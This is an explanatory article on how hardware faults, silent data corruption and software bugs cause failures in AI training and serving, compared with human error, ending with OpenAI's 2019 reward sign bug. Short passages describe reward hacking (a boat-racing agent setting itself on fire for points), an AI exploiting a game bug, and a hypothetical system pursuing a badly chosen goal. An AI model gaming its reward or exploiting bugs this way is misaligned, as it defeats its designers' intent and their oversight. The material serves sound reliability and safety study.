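# Glitches, hardware faults and software errors as causes of catastrophic failure in large AI systems, compared with human error

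## What glitches, failures and human errors are

A glitch is a brief or unexplained malfunction in a machine or program, though in everyday speech the word can mean almost any misbehaviour by a computer. The word is more useful for discussing causes if it means a fault in hardware, software or configuration. Such faults can start in many places in a large artificial intelligence (AI) system. Developers train the biggest models on thousands of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months, then run the finished model on more chips to answer users. Chips wear out, programs contain bugs and engineers enter wrong settings.

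A common claim is that a glitch in a large AI system could cause a catastrophe. For example, Arnold and Toner (2021) warned in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that even advanced AI tools can fail unpredictably and could cripple the systems around them as they enter power plants, hospitals and weapons. Another common claim is that people err more often than machines, so handing work to a machine should make the work safer.

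Both claims can be true at once, although they seem to conflict. In one of Arnold and Toner's fictional scenarios, a chemical company embarrassed by a series of operator errors installs a learned control system that determines when the plant can safely open its exhaust vents. The system proves highly reliable, and the staff come to trust it. Months later, a windstorm disrupts several sensors, the system keeps indicating "safe", and a cloud of chlorine gas escapes through the open vents. Such a plant could have fewer errors than before but a worse accident. Because the scenario is fictional, it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

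### From fault to failure

Testing either claim requires terms that distinguish a cause from its effects. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), defines three. A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is an incorrect part of the system's state, which becomes a failure if its effects reach outside the system. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

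Often, a fault never causes a failure. It can lie dormant for years, like a bug in code that nobody runs. An error can disappear when the program overwrites the incorrect value, or do no harm because the program never uses that value again. Spare components can also mask an error. The chain from fault to error to failure repeats at each level of a system, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it.

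An airliner incident shows the steps. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a short notice from BEA, the French air-accident bureau, the nose-down movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people on board, 22 suffered minor injuries, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive.

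In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) describes the suspected cause, a high-energy particle from space that struck the computer controlling the elevators and ailerons and flipped a bit, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. On this account, the strike was the fault and the flipped bit was the error. The computer then wrongly moved the elevator, which was a failure of the computer and a new fault for the aircraft as a whole. The aircraft's failure was the pitch-down that hurt people.

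There was probably also a second, human-made fault. Daniels, who has written safety-critical software for nearly 45 years, suspects that particles flip bits in aircraft quite often. Airliners mostly survive this because several channels perform the same calculation and the correct ones outvote the wrong one. Airbus found that a recent software release, L104, had left this computer susceptible. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the program kept no spare copies of critical values.

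The cause is not settled. The NTSB's investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026, and the case for a bit flip rests on ruling out other causes. *Single Event Upset*, a note from SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre, recounts that Airbus ran many scenarios on a simulator coupled to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except a bit flip. Airbus spoke publicly of intense solar radiation, but SIDC found no solar particle storm in progress that day and thinks a cosmic ray more likely.

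### Kinds of fault

A transient fault passes by itself, while a permanent fault stays until someone repairs or replaces the part. The difference matters to anyone running thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, because a restart is much easier than a repair. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering interrupted training runs, cites very different figures for the share of failures resolved by a restart on the same hardware: 22.7% in 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs.

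The gap is too large for either number to serve as a general rate. A successful restart also doesn't prove that the problem was a transient fault in a chip. Avižienis and colleagues point out that most bugs left in large, complex software appear only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and are very hard to reproduce. From the outside, such a bug looks much like a transient hardware fault.

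Faults also differ in whether anyone notices them. In a fail-stop failure, the system halts visibly, so the operators lose time but know that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the system keeps running and delivers wrong results. (Avižienis and colleagues instead use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all.) When hardware returns a wrong result without a crash, warning or error code, engineers call it silent data corruption.

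*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a recurring large language model (LLM) training job with about 32,000 GPUs. Of these interruptions, 78% were related to hardware. The job still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. Numerical faults and silent corruption made up only 5.5% of the interruptions, but tracing their causes took from several hours to several days. The true share of silent faults could be higher, since a silent fault is counted only after someone notices it.

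The last distinction is between random hardware faults and design errors. When a particle hits one chip, a second chip doing the same calculation will almost certainly get it right. A design error is present in every copy and recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it do. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical duplicate channels protect against random physical faults because hardware components are assumed to fail independently. Identical channels are useless against a reproducible design error, so engineers need channels that separate teams have designed in different ways.

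Qantas Flight 72 is an example of a design error. In October 2008 this Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. According to SIDC, Australian investigators thought a bit flip was extremely unlikely. One of the aircraft's three air-data units had sent false spikes in its readings of the angle between the wing and the airflow. Because of a design limitation, the flight-control software could misclassify two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart as a stall, and the computers responded by pushing the nose down. The same spikes could have caused the same dive in other aircraft with this software. The JetBlue case seems to combine a random event with a design error, since the particle struck one aircraft but Airbus recalled around 6,000.

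Design errors also occur outside software. Manufacturers sell processors with known flaws in their circuits, which they list as "errata". A wrong setting is a configuration fault. The specification can also be faulty, in which case a system meets it exactly and still fails its users.

### How a large model is trained and run

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to compute an output. For a language model, the output is a prediction of the next piece of text. Training is the search for weights that give good predictions.

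At each training step the program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the predictions were. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. In its simplest form the update is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step. The program takes a very large number of steps, each starting from the weights the last one left. A wrong number in the weights therefore carries over into later steps, which may correct it or build on it.

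No single chip can train a large AI model in a reasonable time. Meta used 16,000 H100 GPUs to train Llama 3 405B, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs in training. GPUs and similar chips are called accelerators. Engineers typically keep several full copies of the model, called replicas, spread each one over many chips, and feed each one different data. The replicas pool their gradients at every step, so a fault in one machine can disturb the whole run.

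Pooling also helps engineers catch faults, because all replicas should hold identical weights after each update. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that periodically computes a short fingerprint of the weights on every replica and compares the results. The developers added it mainly to catch defective GPUs, but it has also exposed bugs in their own training software that made replicas drift apart in the same way.

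A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run. According to *MoFa* (2025), it holds the weights, the optimizer's state (in many methods, running averages of past gradients) and the seeds of the random number generators. After a crash, the run resumes from the latest checkpoint. Silent corruption is harder to handle. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes the typical response as pausing the run, finding the source and going back to an earlier checkpoint. This works only if somebody notices the corruption while a clean checkpoint still exists.

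After this first stage, many developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program or another model, and a bug in it changes what the model learns.

Serving is the stage when people use the model. The developer copies the finished weights to many machines, which compute answers and normally leave the weights unchanged. A temporary arithmetic error may spoil one answer, but a corrupted weight or a bug in the serving software can spoil many until someone reloads the weights or fixes the code.

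### Two senses of "catastrophic"

Engineers and people who worry about AI risk use "catastrophic" for events of very different size. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service. In practice, engineers usually mean a failure that can kill many people or destroy the system. The A320 incident had that potential. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) describes the worst case as an elevator movement that exceeds what the aircraft's structure can bear.

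In debates on AI risk, "catastrophe" often means harm to a whole society or to humanity. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, quote an earlier argument that safety failures in narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, matter about as much as failures in general cybersecurity. According to that argument, the problem is "fundamentally different" for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Williams and Yampolskiy wrote that the AI of their day could do harm only through the power that people put directly in its control. The possible harm therefore grows as people give AI more power.

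A small malfunction can lead to the larger kind of catastrophe if the system is connected to something dangerous. In another of Arnold and Toner's fictional scenarios, a missile-defence system mistakes unusual glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders believe they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike. Evidence about the smaller kind of catastrophe, such as records of injuries on airliners or of ruined training runs, cannot by itself give the odds of harm to a whole society.

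### Glitches and learned aims

Some AI systems cause harm even though every part works as built. Arnold and Toner call some of these cases specification failures, in which the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers meant. Reward hacking is the best-known form. In one laboratory example, the AI in a boat-racing video game learned to set its boat on fire because doing so earned points. Williams and Yampolskiy remark that such a system does not "know" it is breaking rules and simply does what the designers specified. Calling the result a glitch would send engineers looking for a broken part when there is none.

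A third group consists of brittle failures, in which a model fails sharply on inputs unlike its training data even though its hardware works and its aim is as intended.

One way to tell a glitch from a learned aim is to imagine the same model running on flawless hardware with correct code. If the misbehaviour disappears, a glitch was the cause; otherwise, the model has learned it. The answer can depend on which stage one imagines correcting. Suppose a bug in the grader rewards the wrong behaviour during reinforcement learning. The behaviour can then be accurately described as both a learned aim and the result of a glitch. Fixing the bug afterwards leaves the finished model unchanged, but repeating the training with a correct grader would probably remove the behaviour.

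After training, a system pursuing its goal can also run into a fault elsewhere. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 entries in a database of AI incidents and found a small case of this kind, in which the AI in a video game exploited a bug in the game to overpower human players. The game's makers had set the goal of winning, but a system with a learned goal could exploit a bug in the same way. Arnold and Toner give a closer example, a hypothetical chip factory where managers tell a learning system to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The system sends commands that trigger an unknown mechanical flaw in the machines upstream and melt them. Repairing the flaw would not change the system's badly chosen goal.

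### Human error inside machine error

People write the software, choose the settings and draft the specifications. Avižienis and colleagues sorted faults into 31 likely classes, of which only five are natural, meaning they arise without human participation. The other 26 involve a person who did something wrong or failed to act, whether through a slip, a bad decision, lack of competence or malice. The number of classes doesn't show how often each kind of fault occurs, and in the training job with 32,000 GPUs, hardware caused most interruptions.

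So a comparison of machine failure with human error depends partly on how far back one traces the causes. In the JetBlue incident a machine failed, but if Daniels is right, engineers had earlier released software without enough protection against an event their industry has long known about. The definition of a fault as an "adjudged" cause allows for this, since somebody has to decide where to stop tracing. Many failures also result from several faults. The theory of normal accidents starts from that fact and holds that such combinations are unavoidable in some complex systems.

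In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, an engineer doing routine debugging at a regional grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge oversupply of electricity into a public feed. Within seconds, a power company's AI software shuts down several major plants, causing a blackout across the region. The recorded cause would probably depend on where the inquiry was held, with human error recorded at the grid operator and software failure at the power company.

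## How chips silently miscompute during AI training

Silent data corruption is rare on any one chip, but a large training run uses so many chips for so long that developers have to expect some wrong numbers. The main concern is how long their effects last.

### Physical causes

Radiation is the best-known cause. The electric charge left by a particle can flip a bit without damaging the circuit. Engineers call this transient fault a soft error. On the ground, soft errors cause comparatively little silent corruption, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, though they could matter more if companies build data centres in space.

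Defects in the chip are a bigger problem. *LLM-PRISM* describes three ways they arise. Some chips leave the factory with a flaw that the production tests missed. Others contain a weak structure that fails under stress early in service. The rest wear out as use slowly degrades the transistors and the wiring between them.

A defect may hold one point in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1, so any calculation that depends on that point can go wrong. It may also slow a signal slightly. The circuit then works until the voltage, clock speed or temperature leaves too little time for the signal to arrive, and the chip stores the wrong value. Such a chip can pass many tests and still fail occasionally.

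Evidence from real training runs points mainly to defects in the chips. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and identified 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs. They reproduced the corruption on the same GPU in every case, sometimes within seconds and sometimes only after days, which wouldn't happen if a single particle strike had caused it. One GPU passed all the offline tests after a reboot, but the fault came back a month later.

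Data-centre GPUs protect against bit flips in memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few extra check bits with each piece of data. The most common kind can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but it can miss three or more. The check bits show only whether data have changed since the memory stored them. If an arithmetic unit calculates that 2 + 2 = 5, the memory stores the 5 with the correct check bits for a 5 and later returns it with no warning.

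ECC can also miss the single-bit errors it is designed to repair. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in a GPU's memory that never triggered the protection.

### What one flipped bit does

The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. Many developers train models in bfloat16, a number format with 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. The exponent sets the rough size of the number as a power of two, and the fraction supplies the finer detail. For ordinary values the rule is:

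value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction/128)

The number 0.5 has a sign of 0, an exponent of 126 and a fraction of 0. Flipping one of its bits gives these results:

| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent and fraction afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | 0.50390625 |
| Sign bit | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

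In bfloat16, flipping the lowest fraction bit changes a value by less than 1%, which is not much more than normal rounding does, but flipping the top exponent bit produces a number far larger than any a model should contain.

The same flip can make a number tiny. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *TrainSDC*. If the exponent bits are numbered from 0 to 7, changing bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number's size by 2^(2^j), and changing it from 1 to 0 divides by the same factor. The number 4 has a 1 in its top exponent bit, so a flip there shrinks it to about 10^−38. Gradients are often small, and small numbers have a 0 in that bit, so gradients are especially likely to become enormous when it flips.

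Some bit flips produce infinity or "not a number" (NaN), a code for undefined results. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 1 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN. Most arithmetic involving a NaN gives another NaN, so one of them can spread through a model and halt the run.

Hardware faults often flip more than a single bit. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) used more than three million simulator-hours to simulate permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. Of about 600 million corrupted values, 51% were zeros, 48% were other valid but wrong numbers, and only 1% were NaN or infinity. Fewer than 40% of the nonzero wrong numbers had just one flipped bit. Exponent bits flipped least often.

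Training software often checks for NaN and infinity, but these checks would miss nearly all of these errors. The exact shares may not carry over to training, because Tung and colleagues used small test programs whose output memory started out as zeros. Many of the zeros they found were probably places where a fault had stopped the GPU from writing anything.

### Rare faults in large clusters

A fault that is very rare on one device can be almost certain in a big cluster. If events happen independently and at a constant rate on N devices, then:

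P(at least one event) = 1 − exp(−N × rate × time)

Suppose, for illustration, that each device has one event per 1,000 years on average. The owner of a single device would almost certainly never see one. But 16,000 devices running for 54 days add up to about 2,370 device-years, so the expected number of events is about 2.4, and the chance of at least one is about 91%.

Real rates seem to be higher than that. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six unplanned interruptions that silent corruption caused in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta used 16,000 GPUs, so its rate was about one per 400 GPU-years. The 18 incidents at ByteDance work out at one per 220 GPU-years, which would mean about 11 in a run as large and long as Meta's.

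Part of the gap between Meta's and ByteDance's figures may come from how thoroughly each company looked for incidents. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible training failure, so without the new monitoring, its engineers might have counted only those three.

The formula's assumptions also fail in practice, because incidents are concentrated on a few bad GPUs. ByteDance had 13 incidents in the first half of the monitoring period and 5 in the second, after engineers began removing the faulty devices. In a cluster that nobody checks, the incident rate could stay high or even rise as the chips age.

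Silent corruption is still a small part of all hardware problems. *SDCs in the Wild*, a different ByteDance study (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports that hardware failures at Meta occurred about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, and that silent corruption in GPUs caused roughly 1.4% of them. The interval looks a little too short. Tung and colleagues describe the 1.4% as a share of unexpected interruptions. If six events made up 1.4%, there were about 430 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. Rounding doesn't fully explain the difference. The 2.78-hour figure may include planned stops, so it shouldn't be read as a pure hardware failure rate.

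### Defective GPUs at ByteDance

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters that had confirmed silent corruption. Engineers had found 10 in offline tests that used real training workloads. The other 13 were discovered when they interrupted live training jobs.

The faults appeared throughout the working life of the hardware. About 25% of the confirmed cases showed up in testing before deployment, 25% in the first two months of use, 10% within six months and 40% around a year after deployment. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time. The vendor's analysis suggests that repeated heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. These are only a few dozen cases from one company, but they fit ageing much better than defects present from the start.

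Standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. These tests typically run intensive matrix multiplications and check for wrong answers, but many of the defects appeared only for certain operations, number formats or input values. Four GPUs whose faults had first appeared in matrix multiplication gave correct results in both 16-bit formats but wrong ones in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Another test found a GPU that gave wrong results only for inputs within particular ranges. Across the confirmed cases, replays reproduced an error anywhere from every time to once in 100 million tries. The GPUs showed no other signs of a defect, as their temperatures, clock speeds and ECC error counts looked normal.

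The miss rate depends on which GPUs are tested. Lei and colleagues found that the vendor's diagnostics caught only two of eight faulty machines, compared with about 70% in earlier work at ByteDance. They point out that all eight had passed strict stress tests before entering service, which had already removed machines with easily detected faults. The same kind of selection could partly explain the 60% figure. This selection doesn't change the practical lesson for developers, because the GPUs in a training cluster have already passed such tests.

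In one confusing case at ByteDance, engineers ran the same training job ten times on the same cluster, starting from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped suddenly in runs 1 and 2, but runs 3 and 4 went normally. It jumped again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps from before. A bug in the code would normally cause trouble at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. They stopped the training and took the affected machines offline to confirm that a GPU was defective.

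In another case, a GPU miscounted how many pieces of text to send to each part of the model. The wrong count caused a mismatch later, and the program crashed at a correct line of code. Engineers who see such a crash naturally look for a bug in that line, and they can spend days or weeks on it before they consider the hardware.

ByteDance's solution is to replay the calculation on other GPUs and compare the results. Normally this wouldn't work, because healthy GPUs often produce slightly different results. Adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding, and the order can vary from run to run. The developers therefore fixed the order of the sums, the random seeds and the pattern of communication between machines, so that healthy machines would produce identical results, down to the last bit. This changed training speed by less than 0.01%.

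When something looks wrong, a system called SDCHunter splits the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. It compares short fingerprints of the results as they pass from one stage of the model to the next. It finds the group of machines containing the bad GPU in fewer than 100 training steps. Engineers remove that group and resume training within an hour. A slower, layer-by-layer comparison then identifies the individual GPU offline in under an hour, which used to take several days.

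SDCHunter had handled 40 incidents by the time of publication, and Zheng and colleagues also give 40 as the number of defective GPUs it found. It caught every defective GPU in their set of confirmed cases, but the number of defective GPUs that were never confirmed is unknown. When the researchers inserted artificial errors, it caught 91%. SDCHunter starts only after an alarm such as a crash or a jump in the loss, so corruption that triggers no alarm could continue for a long time.

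### Training on faulty machines

Fixing a bad GPU doesn't reveal how it has already affected the model. Ma and colleagues studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained identical models on both, fixing the order of every calculation so that any difference had to come from the faulty hardware. For training from scratch, they used a design similar to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

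In one test, three of the 15 servers made no errors, while the worst got an average of nearly 3% of the values wrong in one part of the model. Errors often came in bursts with long quiet periods between them. The effect on the gradients was modest. Even on the worst server, the gradient error never exceeded 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

The faulty servers had nearly the same loss as the healthy ones, but their weights slowly drifted apart. One faulty server matched its healthy counterpart exactly for about 450 steps, then made an error and quickly drifted away. Servers with very different error rates drifted at similar speeds. Ma and colleagues think that an error mainly acts as a trigger. Training is so sensitive to small changes that a slight nudge puts it on a different path, though not necessarily a worse one, and the two paths then separate without further errors.

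They also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six question-answering tasks. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a narrower use. Most of the models trained on faulty servers were about as accurate as those trained on healthy ones. Their answers differed, but no more than when the researchers trained on a healthy server with the data in a different order.

The one exception was a server where the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model scored zero on that task. Even random guessing on a multiple-choice test scores more than zero, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Similar jumps on other servers came earlier, and those models recovered because they still had correct training steps left.

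These experiments are the most realistic available on what corruption does to a model, but they differ from a large training run. Each model trained entirely on a faulty server, which should exaggerate the harm compared with one bad server among thousands. Other differences should understate the harm: the runs were short, and closely monitoring the calculations reduced the load on the hardware and seemed to make errors less frequent. Ma and colleagues saw no jumps in the loss when training from scratch, but Lei and colleagues saw one in a real job on about 10,000 GPUs.

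### Which errors last

Researchers can't choose where a broken GPU goes wrong, so several groups have inserted errors on purpose. All of these experiments described below used much smaller models than the ones companies sell. They also inserted errors far more often than real hardware produces them, so they are better for comparing kinds of error than for estimating the risk.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* tested the effect of flipping individual bits in a model with 60 million parameters, running on one GPU. Flips in the sign bit and the fraction bits had no noticeable effect, but flips in the exponent bits did measurable harm, and the higher ones often produced NaNs. Errors mostly faded if they occurred in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions. They did more lasting damage in the backward pass, when the program computes the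 gradients, because the gradients directly change the weights.

Developers usually limit this kind of damage with gradient clipping. If the overall size of the gradient exceeds a threshold, the program scales it down:

clipped gradient = gradient × threshold / size of gradient

Gradient clipping works well when a gradient is very large but finite. If the gradient's size is infinite, the scaling factor becomes zero and so does the whole gradient. In a large cluster, one bad GPU could then waste a training step for every machine. The optimizer would still move the weights using momentum from earlier gradients, but the model would learn nothing from that step's data.

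*LLM-PRISM* studied defects that stay in the GPU for the whole run. It simulated faults in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 chip, recorded the patterns of wrong numbers and inserted those patterns into 7,664 training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Depending on the setting, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with normal perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Errors in 1% of the training steps or fewer did not measurably change perplexity, but errors in 5% or more could.

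Some runs turned out much worse than the average, however. When errors occurred at every step in FP16, a 16-bit format, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as the fault-free 28.54, but the worst 5% of runs had a perplexity of at least 192. Some runs had obvious jumps in the loss. Others finished with a loss that was too high but never triggered an alarm, or with a normal loss but weights that had drifted a long way. Some models with near-normal perplexity also did worse on two language tests. This differs from Ma and colleagues' finding that most fine-tuned models performed as well as the healthy ones, perhaps because the GPT-2 models had errors throughout a full training run.

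With the smaller model, failures were much easier to notice in an 8-bit format than in FP16. In the 8-bit format, 42% of runs crashed and only 0.5% finished with noticeably altered perplexity. In FP16, 17% crashed and 11% finished with altered perplexity.

The two studies differ on where errors do most harm. *LLM-PRISM* found that errors in the gradients for the weights did little damage, while errors in the forward pass could be serious. The experiment on one GPU found that forward errors were mostly harmless. A likely reason is that *LLM-PRISM* used 16 GPUs and averaged the weight gradients across them, which diluted an error from any one GPU. The studies also tested different types of error, so neither result is a safe general rule.

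Xia and colleagues studied how errors in individual parts of a Transformer, the design behind most large language models, affect training. They used models with 124 million and 135 million parameters. A Transformer's attention layers compare "queries" with "keys" to work out which earlier words are relevant to the current one, then combine the "values" for those words. Errors in the values, and in the layers that process the result, caused large jumps in the loss that faded with further training. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training.

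The reason seems to be a step that turns the comparison scores into proportions. It shrinks an implausibly large number to one that looks normal, so later checks miss the error. But the model has still drawn on the wrong words, and that mistake affects the next update. In the backward pass, the location of the error mattered much less.

The "lasting damage" may be small, since the final loss in repeated fault-free runs varied by less than 0.0005 and even a tiny difference would stand out. The errors were also extreme, corrupting 100,000 values at a time in 1% of the training steps. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge an error by the size of its immediate effect.

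### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to do every calculation twice and compare the results. Tung and colleagues say this takes twice the normal computing, or three times if the system is also to correct errors by majority vote. That is a lot of extra computing for a run that already needs thousands of GPUs. Each repeat should run on a different GPU, since a defective one could make the same mistake twice.

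Checksums are much cheaper. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. If A and B are matrices and **1** is a column of ones, then:

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side adds up each row of the finished product. The right side gets the same totals with less arithmetic because it doesn't compute the full product. If a row should contain 3 and 5 but the GPU returns 3 and 9, the left side gives 12 and the right side gives 8.

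In practice, rounding makes the two sides of the check differ slightly even on a healthy GPU. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty servers and found them unreliable. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* suggests that the faults in those servers lay outside the circuits that multiply matrices. Lei and colleagues attribute the unreliability of checksums in general to rounding in 16-bit formats. Their system sums the more precise 32-bit results before the GPU rounds them. With 16-bit results, an error had to be about 10,000 times larger for the checksum to catch it as reliably.

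Their system also uses calculations that GPUs already repeat. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recompute them later, so the system can compare fingerprints of the two versions. This caught 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance, and checksums and related warnings caught the other 6. When a checksum looks suspicious, the system repeats the calculation during idle moments to check it. The total slowdown was 0.86% in production, where the system checked only a sample of the multiplications, and reached 2.6% in tests with fuller checking. Other checks later found one more faulty GPU, whose error had occurred in a part of the program that the system didn't cover.

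Another option is to watch for unusual updates and recompute the step. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* describes a detector that looks for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates and slows training by about 1%. In models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, recomputing the flagged steps brought the final loss back to its fault-free level. Without this, each injected error set training back by roughly 30 to 40 steps. However, the researchers switched the fault off during the recomputation. A worn-out GPU might fail again, so a real system would do better to repeat the step on another machine.

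Xia and colleagues recompute only the queries and keys, where errors are hardest to notice later, and monitor the rest of the forward pass for unusual changes in size. They also scale up the gradients before the backward pass. Larger numbers are more likely to have a 1 in the important exponent bits, so a bit flip tends to shrink them instead of making them much larger. Together, these measures slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76% on models with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. The method assumes that errors are temporary, which doesn't fit the persistent defects at ByteDance very well.

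Replay adds less than 4% overhead while it runs, but it needs another method to detect a fault first. A developer could reasonably run checks that take little compute all the time and use replay only to find the faulty GPU.

### Could corruption produce a dangerous model?

These studies measured crashes, jumps in the loss, drifting weights and lower quality, and any claim about other effects is conjecture. None of them looked for a model that was still capable but had become dangerous.

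Random errors seem unlikely to give a model a harmful new goal. A model's abilities depend on a huge number of weights that training has adjusted together, and there is no reason to expect random errors to push those weights in any particular direction. Severe corruption mostly stopped the training or made the model worse. In Ma and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, milder corruption changed the model's answers about as much as reshuffling the data did.

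If a training method produces a safe model on some runs and a dangerous one on others, depending on chance, a flipped bit could determine which one the developer gets. The order of the training data could too, so the main problem would be the method, which perfect hardware wouldn't fix.

Partial damage is a more plausible worry. Developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests in a fairly short stage near the end of training. Corruption then might weaken the refusals while leaving most other abilities intact, and little training would remain to repair the damage. The damage might not show up in the loss, since some of the GPT-2 models had normal loss but still did worse on tests. This is a guess, and the one model that late corruption is known to have ruined was so broken that any test would have caught it. Researchers could find out by fine-tuning models on servers known to be faulty,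 then testing the models' refusals as well as their accuracy.

Random errors tend to point in different directions and partly cancel out, but a sign error in the training code can push every update in the same wrong direction.

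## Software errors that change what a model is trained to do

The defences against silent corruption don't help with a bug in the training code. If the reward formula is wrong, healthy GPUs will compute it as written, and a replay on other GPUs will produce the same result. The model may finish training as capable as ever but with the wrong behaviour reinforced. OpenAI had a bug of this kind in 2019, and Anthropic disclosed a very different one in 2026.

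### OpenAI's sign error

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-2 on people's judgements of its writing. GPT-2 could already write fluent English, and one task was to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Paid labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and chose the most positive one. A second model, called the reward model, learned from about 5,000 of these choices to score any continuation. Reinforcement learning then made GPT-2 more likely to write high-scoring text.

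The score alone is a poor guide, because a reward model is reliable only on text like the samples it learned from. In a test where a classifier of product reviews supplied the score and nothing else restrained the model, it wrote nonsense such as "easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language:

training reward = preference score − β × log(π / ρ)

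Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a piece of text, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm measures the drift. It is large when the model in training is likely to write something the original would almost never have written, such as gibberish.

A bug can reverse the score, the penalty, both or neither. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that a cheerful continuation scores 2, a sexually explicit one −2 and gibberish 0. The penalty is β times the drift. The two fluent texts each have a drift of 10, so each has a penalty of 1. The gibberish has a drift of 200, so its penalty is 20.

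| Signs | Cheerful text | Explicit text | Gibberish | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 2 − 1 = 1 | −2 − 1 = −3 | 0 − 20 = −20 | Fluent, cheerful text |
| Only the score reversed | −2 − 1 = −3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 20 = −20 | Fluent, explicit text |
| Only the penalty reversed | 2 + 1 = 3 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0 + 20 = 20 | Gibberish |
| Both reversed | −2 + 1 = −1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 20 = 20 | Gibberish |

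A reversed penalty would probably have got worse as training went on. Ziegler and colleagues used an automatic control that raised β by up to 2% at a time whenever the drift exceeded a target. Raising β normally pulls the model back towards ordinary language, but with the sign reversed it increases the bonus for gibberish.

The bug came from a refactor, a rewrite meant to leave the code's behaviour unchanged. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post about the same work, the bug flipped the sign of the reward and "also flipped the sign of the KL penalty" (the drift penalty). Read literally, this matches the bottom row of the table, where the result is gibberish, but the model wrote fluent text.

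The account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole formula, including the penalty. Flipping the whole formula would reverse both terms and produce incoherent text, as OpenAI remarks. A second flip, of the penalty alone, would restore the penalty to its proper sign:

−(score + β × drift) = −score − β × drift

The result is the second row, with only the score reversed. This is an inference from the model's output, since neither the post nor the paper includes the faulty code.

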